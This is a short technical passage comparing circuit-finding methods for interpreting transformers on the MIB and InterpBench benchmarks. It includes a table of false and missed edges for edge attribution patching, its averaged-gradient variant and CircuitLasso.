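The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares circuit-finding methods by how well their circuits of various sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of edge attribution patching with averaged gradients performed best on average. These rankings are useful for choosing a method, but they mostly reflect behavioural faithfulness, and including an empty path in a circuit doesn't reduce that.

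InterpBench instead uses small transformers with known circuits, so researchers can count false and missing edges. Yin and colleagues used it to compare CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching and its averaged-gradient variant. The table shows averages over 16 networks, whose true circuits average 3.3 edges.

| Method | False edges | Missed edges | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.85 | 2.23 | 3.08 |
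| Averaged gradients | 0.54 | 1.65 | 2.19 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 2.34 |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the averaged-gradient method and three times as fast. But an empty diagram would have an average of 3.3 edge errors per network, only about one more than the best method in the table.

False edges made up about a quarter of those reported by CircuitLasso and by averaged gradients, and 44% of those reported by plain edge attribution patching. The false edges were concentrated in a few networks. All of CircuitLasso's came from two of the 16 networks, and in one of those, none of the three methods found any correct edges.
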